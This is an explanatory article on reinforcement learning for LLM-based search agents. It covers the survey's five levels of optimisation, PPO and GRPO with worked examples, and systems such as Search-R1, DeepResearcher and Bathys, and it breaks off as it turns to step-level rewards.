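# Reinforcement learning for search agents: what is trained at the single-agent, step, module, multi-agent and system levels

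## Search agents, reinforcement learning and the five levels

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by sending queries to a search engine and reading the results, and that decides when to stop searching. *A Survey of Large Language Model-Based Search Agents* (Xi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines search agents by multi-turn retrieval with dynamic planning, meaning that the agent searches more than once and changes its plan as results come in. The survey's leading example is OpenAI's Deep Research.

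Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a rule or another model scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts search agents trained this way by scope of optimisation, meaning the part of a search system that reinforcement learning changes or gives credit to. Training can act on one agent as a whole, on several cooperating agents, on one module alongside an unchanged model, on individual search steps, or at what the survey calls the system level.

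### One search or several

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means giving a language model retrieved documents to answer from. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They cut Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words and turned each into a vector. Their retriever turned the question into a vector, picked the closest pieces, and passed them with the question to a second model that wrote the answer. Later work often simplified this. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) describes a version in which an off-the-shelf search system fetches Wikipedia text and the researchers join it to the original question. Plain RAG searches once, using the question itself as the query, and then answers.

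The question "Which college did the author of The Dispossessed attend as an undergraduate?" is multi-hop, meaning that answering it requires chaining facts together. An article about the novel names its author, Ursula K. Le Guin, but is unlikely to mention her schooling. The passage in her biography that reports her degree from Radcliffe College may not mention the novel. A retriever that matches the whole question against short passages will mostly return text about the book, so with plain RAG the model gets the author's name but not her college. A search agent can first search for the novel's author and then search for where Le Guin studied. It could not write the second query before seeing the first result unless it already knew the author.

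Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *Search-R1* how much the chaining matters. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on seven sets of questions, with and without plain RAG. On the three sets of general questions, one search raised the share of exactly correct answers by 17.7 to 25.2 percentage points. On the four multi-hop sets, the change ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 11.6.

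### Search as a decision process

To apply reinforcement learning, researchers describe the search task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. Lin and colleagues build theirs from these parts:

- The state is what the model has in view: the question, its reasoning so far, its earlier queries and the passages that came back. After one search in the example, the state includes the name Le Guin.
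- An action is the next move. The model can issue or reword a query, select documents, call some other tool, or stop and answer.
- The environment is whatever responds to those moves, here a search engine and the collection behind it.
- The transition is the change from one state to the next, as when the engine returns passages and they join the context.
- The reward is a number. It can reflect the correctness of the answer, the quality of the process, or costs such as the number of searches.

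The model being trained is the policy, which gives a probability to each possible action in each state. A trajectory is one complete attempt at a question, from the first word of reasoning to the answer. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. If the only reward is a 1 for a correct final answer, and γ is 1, the total reward is the score of that answer.

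*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary reinforcement learning on language models, which it treats as a degenerate process with a single step, in which the model answers a prompt and the response is scored. It models agents as acting over many steps in an environment they can only partly observe. This fits search well because the agent sees only what the engine returns, not the whole collection, and an empty result may mean that the fact is missing or that the query was bad. Lin and colleagues' simpler formulation still works because its state includes the whole history.

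Lin and colleagues treat a whole query as one action, but in this literature "action" can also mean a single token, which is a word or a piece of one. A language model writes a query token by token, and the training algorithms adjust the probabilities of tokens. Crediting a good query therefore means adjusting the probabilities of some tokens more than others. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps, components or agents deserve the reward.

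### Why not just prompt, or imitate?

The easiest way to build a search agent is to prompt an existing model to alternate reasoning with searching, as IRCoT and ReAct do, without changing its weights. With small models, this can do worse than searching once on the model's behalf, as plain RAG does. In Jin and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, plain RAG averaged 30.4% exactly correct answers over the seven question sets, while IRCoT averaged 23.9% and Search-o1, another prompted agent, averaged 20.6%. This result may not extend to much stronger models. *Harness-Search* (2026) reports benefits from coordinating several roles around off-the-shelf models before any task-specific training.

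Supervised fine-tuning goes further and trains the model on demonstrations of good trajectories, raising the probability of each token the demonstrator wrote. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), imitation can teach anything that people can demonstrate, but not what they can only judge. The model copies the expert's path without learning why the path was good or what to do when no example fits. For instance, if every demonstration finds the author on the first search, the model has no example to copy when its own first search returns only reviews of the novel.

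*What Broke & Why* also claims that a student trained by imitation can at best equal the demonstrator. This seems too strong, because a student that learns only from its teacher's successes could in principle beat the teacher's average, and builders rarely train on everything the teacher produces. *OffSeeker* (2026), for example, describes sampling trajectories from proprietary models and keeping 33,000 after checks that included whether the answer was correct.

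Cost is a stronger argument for reinforcement learning. A demonstration for a search agent has to contain every sub-query, the reasoning between queries and the retrieved text, and *SAGE* (2026) notes that such gold trajectories are expensive to collect. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, which scores only the final answer, needs just questions with known answers. For the example, the entire annotation is "Radcliffe College". *SAGE* stresses that the question-answer pairs still have to be good. Distillation, in which a strong model writes the demonstrations for a weaker one, partly weakens the cost argument. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) lists it as one of two main ways to build such data automatically, along with repeatedly fine-tuning a model on data it has produced itself.

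Calling a search engine also creates a mathematical obstacle to training. Lewis and colleagues could train their retriever and answer-writer together, without labels saying which documents to fetch, because the retriever's probability for each document entered the formula for the answer's probability. They could therefore calculate how a small change in the retriever's weights would change the result. An agent's query is a string of text sent to a separate program, and derivatives can't be calculated through that program. Jin and colleagues give this as one reason why ordinary end-to-end gradient training does not apply. Policy-gradient methods avoid the problem because they use the derivative of the log-probability of what the model wrote, multiplied by a score for how well the attempt went, and this doesn't require knowing how the search engine works internally.

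Training a model on fresh attempts, meaning those generated by its current version, may help even without the rest of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-weight model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. In one run the starting model generated all the solutions, and in another the current model generated them as training went on. The two runs were comparable early on, but the second was clearly ahead later on both benchmarks. This comparison isolates the effect of fresh attempts, although it was done in mathematics rather than search.

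Many builders combine supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The search agent in *What Broke & Why* needed supervised warm-up before it produced anything well-formed enough to grade, and *Iris* (2026) describes repeated cycles of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement stage may not always help. *Harness-Search* reports that GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuned on only 1,132 responses from GPT-5.5's trajectories, beat Harness-1, which had both kinds of training, on every reported metric. The two systems also differ in the software around the model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but it is evidence that imitation is not obsolete.

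### PPO and GRPO

Most of these systems use one of two algorithms or a variant of one. Both rely on the advantage, written A, which is how much better an action or trajectory did than expected. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO. For the token written at step t, let ρₜ be its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the trajectory. The ratio starts at 1 and moves as training proceeds. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

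min( ρₜ Aₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ )

where "clip" holds the ratio between its two limits and ε is a small constant such as 0.2. Take a token with an advantage of +1. Raising its probability improves the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2, and after that there is nothing more to gain. With an advantage of −1, the incentive to lower the probability runs out at 0.8. The minimum makes the rule lopsided on purpose. If a bad token has somehow become more probable, with a ratio of 1.5, the objective counts the full −1.5 and not the clipped −1.2, so the pressure to correct it remains.

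Clipping is meant to let the algorithm take several optimisation passes over the same batch of attempts, which take a lot of resources to collect, without making the policy much worse. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 gave an average score of 0.82. With neither clipping nor any other restraint, the average was −0.39, worse than random, mainly because of one task.

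PPO usually computes advantages using a value model, a second network that learns to predict the eventual reward from each state. Suppose it predicts 0.3 before the first search and 0.6 once the name Le Guin appears. The rise of 0.3 counts in favour of the query that caused it, even though the only reward comes at the end. (The usual estimator, generalised advantage estimation, sums such changes, giving less weight to later ones.) PPO can therefore in principle distinguish useful searches from useless ones without rewarding them individually, but how well it does so depends on the value model. *DeepSeekMath* points out that when only the last token receives a reward, it may be hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token. The value model is also typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantially to memory use.

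*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to do without it. The policy makes G attempts at the same question, and the group supplies the expectation. For attempt i with reward rᵢ,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and every token of the attempt receives that same Aᵢ. The clipped objective carries over from PPO. *DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The team used 64 attempts per question; four are enough to see the arithmetic. Suppose the model handles the Le Guin question like this:

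| Attempt | Searches | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The author, then Le Guin's education | Radcliffe College | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | The original question, once | Columbia University | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | The author, then Le Guin's education | Columbia University | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Le Guin's education only, with the author recalled from memory | Radcliffe College | 1 | +1 |

The mean reward is 0.5, so the attempts deviate from it by +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Each squared deviation is 0.25, so their average is also 0.25, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.5. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by three instead of four and gives advantages of about ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, group size and the diversity of rewards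 among the things that affect the estimate.

Attempts 1 and 3 made the same two searches. Attempt 3 failed only at the end, when the model mistook the university where Le Guin earned her master's degree for her undergraduate college. GRPO raises the probability of those queries for attempt 1 and lowers it for attempt 3, and the two updates roughly cancel. The model therefore learns something from this group about reading a biography, but almost nothing about the searches that found it. Over many questions, useful queries should appear more often in successful attempts, so GRPO still provides a noisy signal about them. *DeepSeekMath* includes a variant with process rewards, which score the intermediate steps. It normalises the step scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards.

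When every attempt in a group succeeds, or every attempt fails, each reward equals the group mean and all the advantages are zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but the group still provides no training signal. In a nearly uniform group, dividing by the small standard deviation enlarges the advantages. With rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the standard deviation is about 0.43 and the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model gets almost always right or almost always wrong.

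### Question sets and metrics

Seven question sets recur in this research. Jin and colleagues class Natural Questions (NQ), TriviaQA and PopQA as general question answering, and HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle as multi-hop. The Le Guin question is multi-hop. They trained their agents only on questions from NQ and HotpotQA, so the other five sets test whether a skill carries over to unfamiliar questions. The agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and got three passages per query. Experiments on a fixed copy cost less and are repeatable, but the copy is much more orderly than the web.

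BrowseComp and GAIA are the usual tests for search agents on the open web. BrowseComp has 1,266 hard questions with short answers that are easy to check. According to *AgentFugue* (2026), BrowseComp's writers designed the questions so that no single query could reach the answer. GAIA covers reasoning, web browsing and general tool use, according to *BrowseMaster* (2025), so a GAIA score only partly measures search ability.

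Running all of BrowseComp is expensive, so researchers use different subsets of it. *BrowseMaster* uses 200 randomly drawn questions. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) introduces a subset of 120, half for development and half for validation. BrowseComp scores from different papers may well be based on different questions.

Exact match (EM) is the strictest common metric, and it often serves as the training reward too. An answer scores 1 if it equals a reference answer after normalisation, and 0 otherwise. Normalisation typically removes differences in capitals, punctuation and articles. If the reference is "Radcliffe College", the answer "Radcliffe" scores 0, though most readers would accept it. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the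 reference's words that appear in the answer). "Radcliffe" has a precision of 1 and a recall of one half, so its F1 is 0.67. But the wrong answer "Columbia College" also gets an F1 of 0.5, because it shares the word "College" with the reference.

A language model acting as judge can grade an answer by its meaning rather than its wording, which suits the open web, where correct answers come in many forms. The score then depends partly on the judge, and a different judge might accept different answers. *BrowseMaster* used xVerify-9B to grade answers on BrowseComp and GPT-4o to grade those on GAIA. None of these metrics shows how the agent reached its answer, so Lin and colleagues also list measures of retrieval quality, the number of queries, response time and the information gained per step.

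### The survey's five levels

Lin and colleagues group the five levels under three headings: agent level, which covers single-agent optimisation and multi-agent coordination; module and step level; and system level. Because these names describe little of what happens in training, it helps to ask which weights change at each level, what the reward measures, and which tokens or agents receive the credit.

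| Level | Which weights change? | What does the reward measure? | What receives the credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent | Those of the one model that searches and answers | Usually the correctness of its own final answer | The tokens the model wrote, from first query to answer |
| Multi-agent | Those of several cooperating agents, or of a planner that directs them | The team's answer, sometimes with costs or a separate score for each role | The agents in training, through a shared reward or role by role |
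| Module | Those of a searching or planning component; the answer-writer stays frozen | How well the frozen model answers with the component's help | The component's own tokens |
| Step | Usually those of a single search agent | The worth of a query, retrieval or refinement, often alongside the final answer | Ideally the tokens of the step that earned the reward |
| System | Whichever ones the user of a training platform selects | Whatever the chosen task defines | Whatever the chosen algorithm specifies |

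At the single-agent level, one policy decides when to search, what to ask, how to read the results and when to stop. Search-R1 is the survey's representative example. Multi-agent systems divide this work among specialized agents. In SIRAG, one agent controls when to search and another filters the documents, and both train on a shared reward. Module-level systems such as s3 train only the searcher and keep the model that writes the answer frozen. If the searcher fetched the right page of Le Guin's biography and the frozen model still answered "Columbia University", the searcher could lose reward for the frozen model's mistake.

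Step-level optimisation gives feedback on individual search actions. StepSearch, for example, rewards a search for the new information it adds and penalises redundancy. In the Le Guin group above, such a reward could have credited the queries in attempt 3 even though its answer was wrong.

The system level is harder to define. Lin and colleagues describe it as reinforcement learning that improves whole search infrastructures, including how they allocate resources and manage workflows. The works they discuss there, AgentGym-RL, RAG-Gym and VerlTool, are platforms for developing, training and evaluating agents, so the system level's row in the table has no definite answers.

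The levels are defined by different criteria, so a system can belong to more than one. Single-agent, multi-agent and module-level training differ mainly in which weights are updated, while step-level training differs in what is rewarded and where credit is assigned. For example, a model that searches and answers by itself and is also rewarded for every query is trained at both the single-agent and step levels. The survey lists DeepResearcher as both single-agent and module-level.

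## One model trained end to end

Single-agent training updates the weights of one model, which does the whole job, and leaves the search engine unchanged. The reward for the final answer applies to every token the model wrote. This is by far the most common arrangement. Lin and colleagues list 37 such systems, compared with five that train several cooperating agents.

### How Search-R1 works

Search-R1 is a good system to start with because it is simple and later ones keep most of its design. Its prompt tells the model to put its reasoning, each search query and its final answer between different pairs of tags. The prompt allows any number of searches. Jin and colleagues deliberately left out advice on when to search or how to word a query, so that they could see what the model learned from training alone.

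Each attempt at a question is a loop:

1. The model writes until it closes a query, closes an answer or ends its output.
2. After a query, the software sends the text to the retriever and pastes the top three passages into the context, inside a fourth pair of tags. The model continues from there with the passages in view.
3. After an answer, the attempt ends.
4. If the model has produced neither, the software inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and the model tries again.

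The model can take up to four actions, one per pass through the loop. Answering counts as an action, so it can search up to three times before it answers. That is enough for the Le Guin question, which needs two searches.

The reward is the exact match (EM) score of the final answer alone, however sensible the searches were. Jin and colleagues added no reward for following the format, because the trained model followed it anyway. They avoided a learned judge, partly because it would require extra computation and partly because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the exact form of the reward.

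### Masking the retrieved text

The text of an attempt contains some tokens that the model generated and others that the software inserted. PPO and GRPO normally compute their updates over all of them. Suppose the model writes a ten-token query, gets back 400 tokens of Le Guin's biography and answers correctly. The update would make the query more probable, but most of it would go toward making the model more likely to write out the biography. After a wrong answer, the update would make the model less likely to produce the biography's wording, even if the biography was a good source. The model shouldn't be credited or blamed for those tokens, because it didn't generate them.

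Jin and colleagues therefore give each token an indicator Iₜ, which is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if it came from the search engine. With the same ratio ρₜ and advantage Aₜ as in ordinary PPO, the objective for one attempt becomes

(1 / Σ Iₜ) × Σ Iₜ min( ρₜ Aₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ )

Both sums run over the whole attempt. Dividing by Σ Iₜ gives an average over the model's own tokens, so a long passage doesn't dilute the update. The passages stay in the context, so everything the model writes afterwards still depends on them.

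Masking raised the 7B base model's average EM over the seven question sets from 0.343 to 0.431, with higher scores on every set. It raised the 3B base model's average from 0.262 to 0.303.

### What the training achieved

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights, and later 14 billion. They used both the base version of each model, which has only learned to continue text, and the "instruct" version, which has also been trained to follow instructions. The retriever was E5, which matches queries to passages by comparing vectors. Training ran for 500 steps on one machine with eight H100 processors, which is modest for the field.

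| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG, no training | 0.270 | 0.304 | 0.281 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.176 | 0.207 | 0.250 |
| Reinforcement learning without search (base) | 0.229 | 0.276 | 0.357 |
| Search-R1 (base) | 0.303 | 0.431 | 0.479 |
| Search-R1 (instruct) | 0.325 | 0.385 | 0.433 |

The third row is a control, using models that had the same questions and the same kind of training but no search engine. At 7B they reached only 0.276, so practice at reasoning and answering can't account for most of Search-R1's advantage. Search access alone doesn't explain the advantage either, since the untrained prompted agents did worse than plain RAG at this size.

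The gains over plain RAG were largest on multi-hop questions. The 7B base model scored 0.196 on MuSiQue, against 0.058 for plain RAG, and 0.432 on Bamboogle, against 0.208. On TriviaQA, where one search is often enough, it scored 0.638 against 0.585. The model was not trained on any of these three datasets, so it had learned something more general than how to answer questions from NQ and HotpotQA, its training sets. The 3B base model scored only 0.088 on Bamboogle, against 0.080 for plain RAG, so it seems to have learned very little about chaining searches.

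There is a gap in this comparison. Plain RAG had no training, and none of the baselines applies reinforcement learning to a model that searches once and then answers. The results therefore don't show how much of the gain comes from better queries and how much from better use of the passages. (Other researchers have since approached this by giving Search-R1's documents to a frozen model.)

The average also varied with the number of passages per query, from 0.375 with one to 0.431 with three and 0.400 with five. Jin and colleagues suspect that a single passage often misses the needed fact, while five bring in enough irrelevant text to make the model rely less on its search results.

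*ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), from a second group, got similar results with a different algorithm, reward and set of training questions. It used GRPO, masked the search results and trained only on MuSiQue. The reward was the F1 score of the answer, or 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. The 7B instruct model reached 43.5% EM on HotpotQA, compared with 31.9% for plain RAG, and 42.4% on Bamboogle, compared with 20.8%.

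### PPO or GRPO?

Jin and colleagues trained four models with both PPO and GRPO. The 7B base model scored 0.431 with PPO and 0.350 with GRPO. The other three models scored higher with GRPO, but only by about 0.01 each, so most of the evidence for PPO comes from one model.

The training curves differed more consistently. GRPO improved faster at first, because PPO has to train its value model before its advantage estimates are useful. But after many steps GRPO's reward collapsed, while PPO's remained stable. When a run collapsed, Jin and colleagues tested the last checkpoint before that point, so a low GRPO score may partly reflect how early the collapse happened.

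Another experiment varied the number of attempts GRPO compares for each question, and the final model did best with no comparison at all. The average score was 0.350 with groups of five, 0.363 with groups of three and 0.410 with a single attempt. Subtracting the group mean from a single reward would always give an advantage of zero, so in that case the method reduces to REINFORCE, a much older algorithm that needs no group average. REINFORCE learned more slowly but was more stable, and it did better on most of the question sets outside the training data.

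Other settings can matter just as much, so it would be a mistake to generalise too much from this. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) varied the batch size in this style of training. Two runs with batches of 32 averaged 44.6 and 49.1 over five question sets, while three with batches of 512, the size Jin and colleagues used, averaged between 38.7 and 43.1. The small-batch runs also searched more often.

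Most later builders chose variants of GRPO anyway. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) instead describes training a report-writing agent with PPO. It argues that methods without a value model have more trouble telling a good attempt from a lucky one, and that this gets worse as tasks get longer. That is plausible, but Jin and colleagues' experiments allowed at most four actions per attempt, too few to show whether it is true.

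### Moving to the live web

A fixed copy of Wikipedia always responds, returns the same results for the same query and contains most of the answers, while the web does none of this reliably. *The Landscape of LLM-Based Search Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes scores on a fixed collection, which isolate retrieval and reasoning, from scores on a live one, which also test whether the agent can handle changing pages and rankings.

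*DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model directly on live search results. The learning method is close to Search-R1's, with GRPO, masking and a reward based only on the final output. The reward is the answer's F1 score, or −1 if the format is wrong. Much of the new work was in keeping the web connection running. Each training step uses 16 attempts at each of 256 questions, or 4,096 attempts in total, with up to ten tool calls per attempt. Zheng and colleagues spread these calls over 50 servers, retried failed requests, worked around providers' limits on queries per second, and stored search results for reuse, for example for seven days. A separate reading agent read long web pages one segment at a time and passed on the relevant parts.

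They also removed questions that the model could answer from memory. They sampled ten answers to each question from the untrained model and dropped the question if any of them contained the correct answer. If these questions had stayed in, the model could have earned rewards without learning to search.

With GPT-4o-mini as judge, DeepResearcher scored 72.8% on Bamboogle, compared with 57.6% for Search-R1. It led by less than two points on NQ and HotpotQA, and Search-R1 had higher F1 scores on both. Zheng and colleagues conclude that training on the real web is a fundamental requirement for research agents.

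I don't think their evidence supports this.

In these tests, Search-R1 could search only its copy of Wikipedia, while DeepResearcher could search the whole web, and some Bamboogle questions need facts from outside Wikipedia. DeepResearcher had also trained on two more of the question sets than Search-R1. A fairer test would train one copy of a model on a fixed collection and another on the live web, then compare them on live search.

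Later teams have mostly tried to avoid the live web during training. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) describes an agent that trains on a fixed snapshot of the web and uses live search only for testing. *LiteResearcher* (2026) identifies the real web's noise and instability as the main bottleneck, and replaces the real web with an isolated virtual version. Some teams remove the search engine altogether. According to *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), ZeroSearch has a language model generate the search results during training, at a small fraction of the cost and with no loss in answer quality.

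### Longer searches

Four actions, or even ten, are too few for many hard questions. An agent can't learn a 40-step strategy if its attempts always stop at step ten. In *Beyond Ten Turns*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) raised the limit to 128 turns for their agent, ASearcher.

Long attempts are difficult to train on because they vary so much in length. In ordinary batch training, the model's weights can't change until every attempt in the batch has finished. If most attempts take five searches and one takes a hundred, processors sit idle while the last one runs. ASearcher trains asynchronously, so some machines keep generating attempts while others update the model with those that have finished. The drawback is that a long attempt may come from weights that are slightly out of date by the time the trainer uses it.

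ASearcher also fits the definition of single-agent training more closely than DeepResearcher. Its model has a search engine and a browser, and it summarises long web pages itself. The final reward trains those summaries along with the queries and the reasoning.

Long attempts are useful only if the questions require them. Gao and colleagues cut a set of 304,000 existing questions to 16,000. They dropped any question that an already trained model never solved in 16 attempts, solved at least half the time, or solved with at most one search. They also built an agent that makes questions harder, either by adding facts that the solver has to look up or by making details vaguer, such as changing "Catskill Mountain Railroad" to "a historic mountain railway".

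During training, some attempts went past 100 tool calls and 400,000 generated tokens. The final agent, based on the 32-billion-weight model QwQ-32B, averaged 58.7% on GAIA and 51.1% on xbench-DeepSearch, a set of difficult search questions. Reinforcement learning raised those scores by 15.0 and 22.4 points. These are large gains for a model that could already reason well, but the experiment changed the questions, the turn limit and the training system together, so it doesn't show how much the longer attempts contributed.

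Gao and colleagues also trained smaller models using only a local collection of documents, and these models generalised surprisingly well to real web search. This is further evidence that training doesn't have to happen on the live web.

### WebSailor-V2: simulator first, web second

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *WebSailor-V2*, used both simulated and real environments. They built a simulator from an offline copy of Wikipedia, with tools that imitate web search and browsing, to test algorithms and training data quickly and cheaply. They then trained the final agent with real web tools, accessed through software that stored results, retried failures and switched to backup sources.

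That layer protects the reward as well as the schedule. If a page fails to load and the agent then answers wrongly, training penalizes the agent for a network fault. Li and colleagues point out that such failures make it hard to tell a bad policy from an unreliable environment.

Unlike Search-R1, WebSailor-V2 starts with supervised fine-tuning, because on hard questions an untrained model would succeed too rarely to learn much from its rewards. The separate scores show what each stage added:

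| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 24.4 | 35.3 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 28.3 | 44.1 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| GAIA (103 text-only questions) | 66.0 | 74.1 |

Li and colleagues also checked whether the agent could now solve new questions or only solved the same ones more reliably. On BrowseComp, reinforcement learning raised both the success rate on a single attempt and the chance of at least one success in three attempts. On GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch, the single-attempt rate rose clearly but the three-attempt rate barely moved. The model could usually answer these easier questions before training, and it mostly learned to do so on the first try.

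The algorithm is a modified GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also leaves some failed attempts out of training, such as those that reached the length limit before answering. When Li and colleagues trained on all failures, the model eventually stopped following the output format.

They nevertheless think the algorithm matters less than good data and a stable environment. As evidence, they report that training directly on BrowseComp's test questions worked much worse than training on their own synthetic ones. They suggest that the 1,266 human-written questions are too few and too varied to learn from.

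### Where this training stands in 2026

*Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stronger agent. It is Qwen3.6-27B trained first with supervised fine-tuning, then with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) on stored attempts labelled as desirable or undesirable, and finally with reinforcement learning on fresh attempts.

The third stage handles searches that outgrow the model's context window. The software compresses the context when it gets too long, for instance by summarising earlier material, so that the agent can continue. In training, this splits one attempt into segments, each with a different visible history. Chen and colleagues evaluate each segment using the context the model had at the time, and give every segment the reward of the whole attempt.

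Weighting each segment's advantage by its share of the tokens also keeps tokens in short segments from counting more than tokens in long ones. Suppose the model writes 9,000 tokens before a compression and 1,000 after it. If training averages over each segment separately, each token in the short segment counts nine times as much as one in the long segment. Multiplying the segments' advantages by 0.9 and 0.1 makes all the tokens count equally.

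On a fixed sample of 200 BrowseComp questions, the agent scored 65.0% after fine-tuning, 66.5% after KTO and 75.5% after reinforcement learning. Two simpler versions of the reinforcement learning stage scored 66.0% and 64.0%, no better than skipping it, so the details of the method seem to matter more here than Li and colleagues' experience suggests. But on the Chinese version of BrowseComp, reinforcement learning lowered the score from 75.8% to 72.0%.

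Part of the improvement came from finishing more attempts on time, as the share that reached an answer rose from 73.5% to 94.0%. If unfinished attempts count as wrong, accuracy among the finished ones fell from about 90% to 80%, perhaps because the agent was completing harder questions.

Bathys 27B scored 80.5% on the full set of 1,266 BrowseComp questions. For this test, the agent also checked its own work and tried again if the check failed. *Bathys* reports scores of 84.4% for GPT-5.5, 84.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 83.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model about 60 times larger than Bathys 27B. The paper doesn't describe how those models learned to search, so their scores are not evidence for or against end-to-end training.

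Reinforcement learning explains only part of the rise from WebSailor-V2's 35.3% to 80.5% in little more than a year. Better starting models explain much of it, since Qwen3.6-27B scored 52.0% before Chen and colleagues trained it. The software around the model also affects the score, and Chen and colleagues describe their results as measurements of the model and its software together.

Live search creates another problem for these scores, because the web may contain the benchmark's answers, as *SkyRL-Agent* (2025) warns. Chen and colleagues blocked all pages from Hugging Face, which hosts many datasets, and filtered out results that reproduced the test questions, but they still can't rule out leaks.

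Other recent systems use much of the same engineering. *REDSearcher* (2026) describes asynchronous training on attempts of up to 128,000 tokens, and *QUEST* (2026) combines asynchronous training with stored search results. *LexiHorizon* (2026) applies reinforcement learning for long searches to a 9-billion-parameter model. End-to-end training is no longer limited to short Wikipedia searches like those in Search-R1, but for the strongest documented agent it was the last stage of a longer training process.

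### One reward for the whole search

All these systems share the weakness in the Le Guin example. When the model made the right searches but misread the biography, GRPO gave its good first query the same negative advantage as its wrong answer.

PPO's value model helps less than one might expect. Jin and colleagues set both discounting parameters in their advantage estimate to 1. A token's advantage is then the final reward minus the value model's prediction at that point, ignoring the small penalty for drifting from the original model. If the value model predicts a 0.3 chance of success before the first search, the tokens of that query get an advantage of −0.3 when the final answer is wrong and +0.7 when it is right.

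The training signal is right on average over many attempts, but very noisy in any single one. If finding Le Guin's name raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6, the query's average advantage is 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.3, which is exactly the improvement it caused. Search-R1 could train despite this noise because its attempts were short and it made a great many of them.

The noise is a bigger problem in longer searches. An ASearcher attempt may contain a hundred tool calls, and a single misreading near the end can turn all of them into negative examples. A lucky answer, likewise, rewards every pointless search before it. Compressing the context doesn't help, since Bathys still scores every segment by the same final result. The most direct remedy is to reward individual search steps as well as the answer.

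## Rewarding individual search steps

Step-level training can change the reward, the credit assignment, or both. A step reward scores an individual step, for example by whether a query found a useful page. With step credit, the algorithm computes a separate advantage for each step, and this determines which tokens a score affects.

### What the reward measures and where the credit lands

When only the final answer counted, the two good queries in attempt 3 at the Le Guin question got the same advantage of −1 as its wrong answer.

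Suppose the software adds 0.5 to the reward of any attempt in which a retrieved passage contains "Radcliffe College". The four attempts now score 1.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.5, and attempt 3's advantage rises to −0.58. The bonus is a step reward, but the credit is still shared across the whole attempt. Attempt 3 is scored more fairly overall, but its two good queries still become less likely, and its wrong answer is penalized less than before.

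Step credit needs a score for each step. Suppose a search earns 1 for finding the author and 3 for finding the biography. The searches then score 1 and 3 in attempt 1, 1 in attempt 2, 1 and 3 in attempt 3, and 3 in attempt 4. The mean of the six scores is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so normalising them turns each 1 into −1 and each 3 into +1. The final answers keep their own normalised scores of +1 or −1. If a step's advantage is its own normalised score plus those of everything after it, attempt 3 looks like this:

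| Tokens in attempt 3 | Final answer only | Step reward added to the total | Separate credit for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First query (the author) | −1 | −0.58 | −1 |
| Second query (Le Guin's education) | −1 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | −0.58 | −1 |

In attempt 1, the same two queries get +1 and +2. Training on both attempts therefore makes the second query more likely, whereas its updates cancelled when only the final answer was rewarded. The updates for the first query still cancel. Separate credit depends on the quality of the step scores, and this query scored below the group's average because it didn't reveal the college, even though finding the author was essential.

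### Adding step scores to the total

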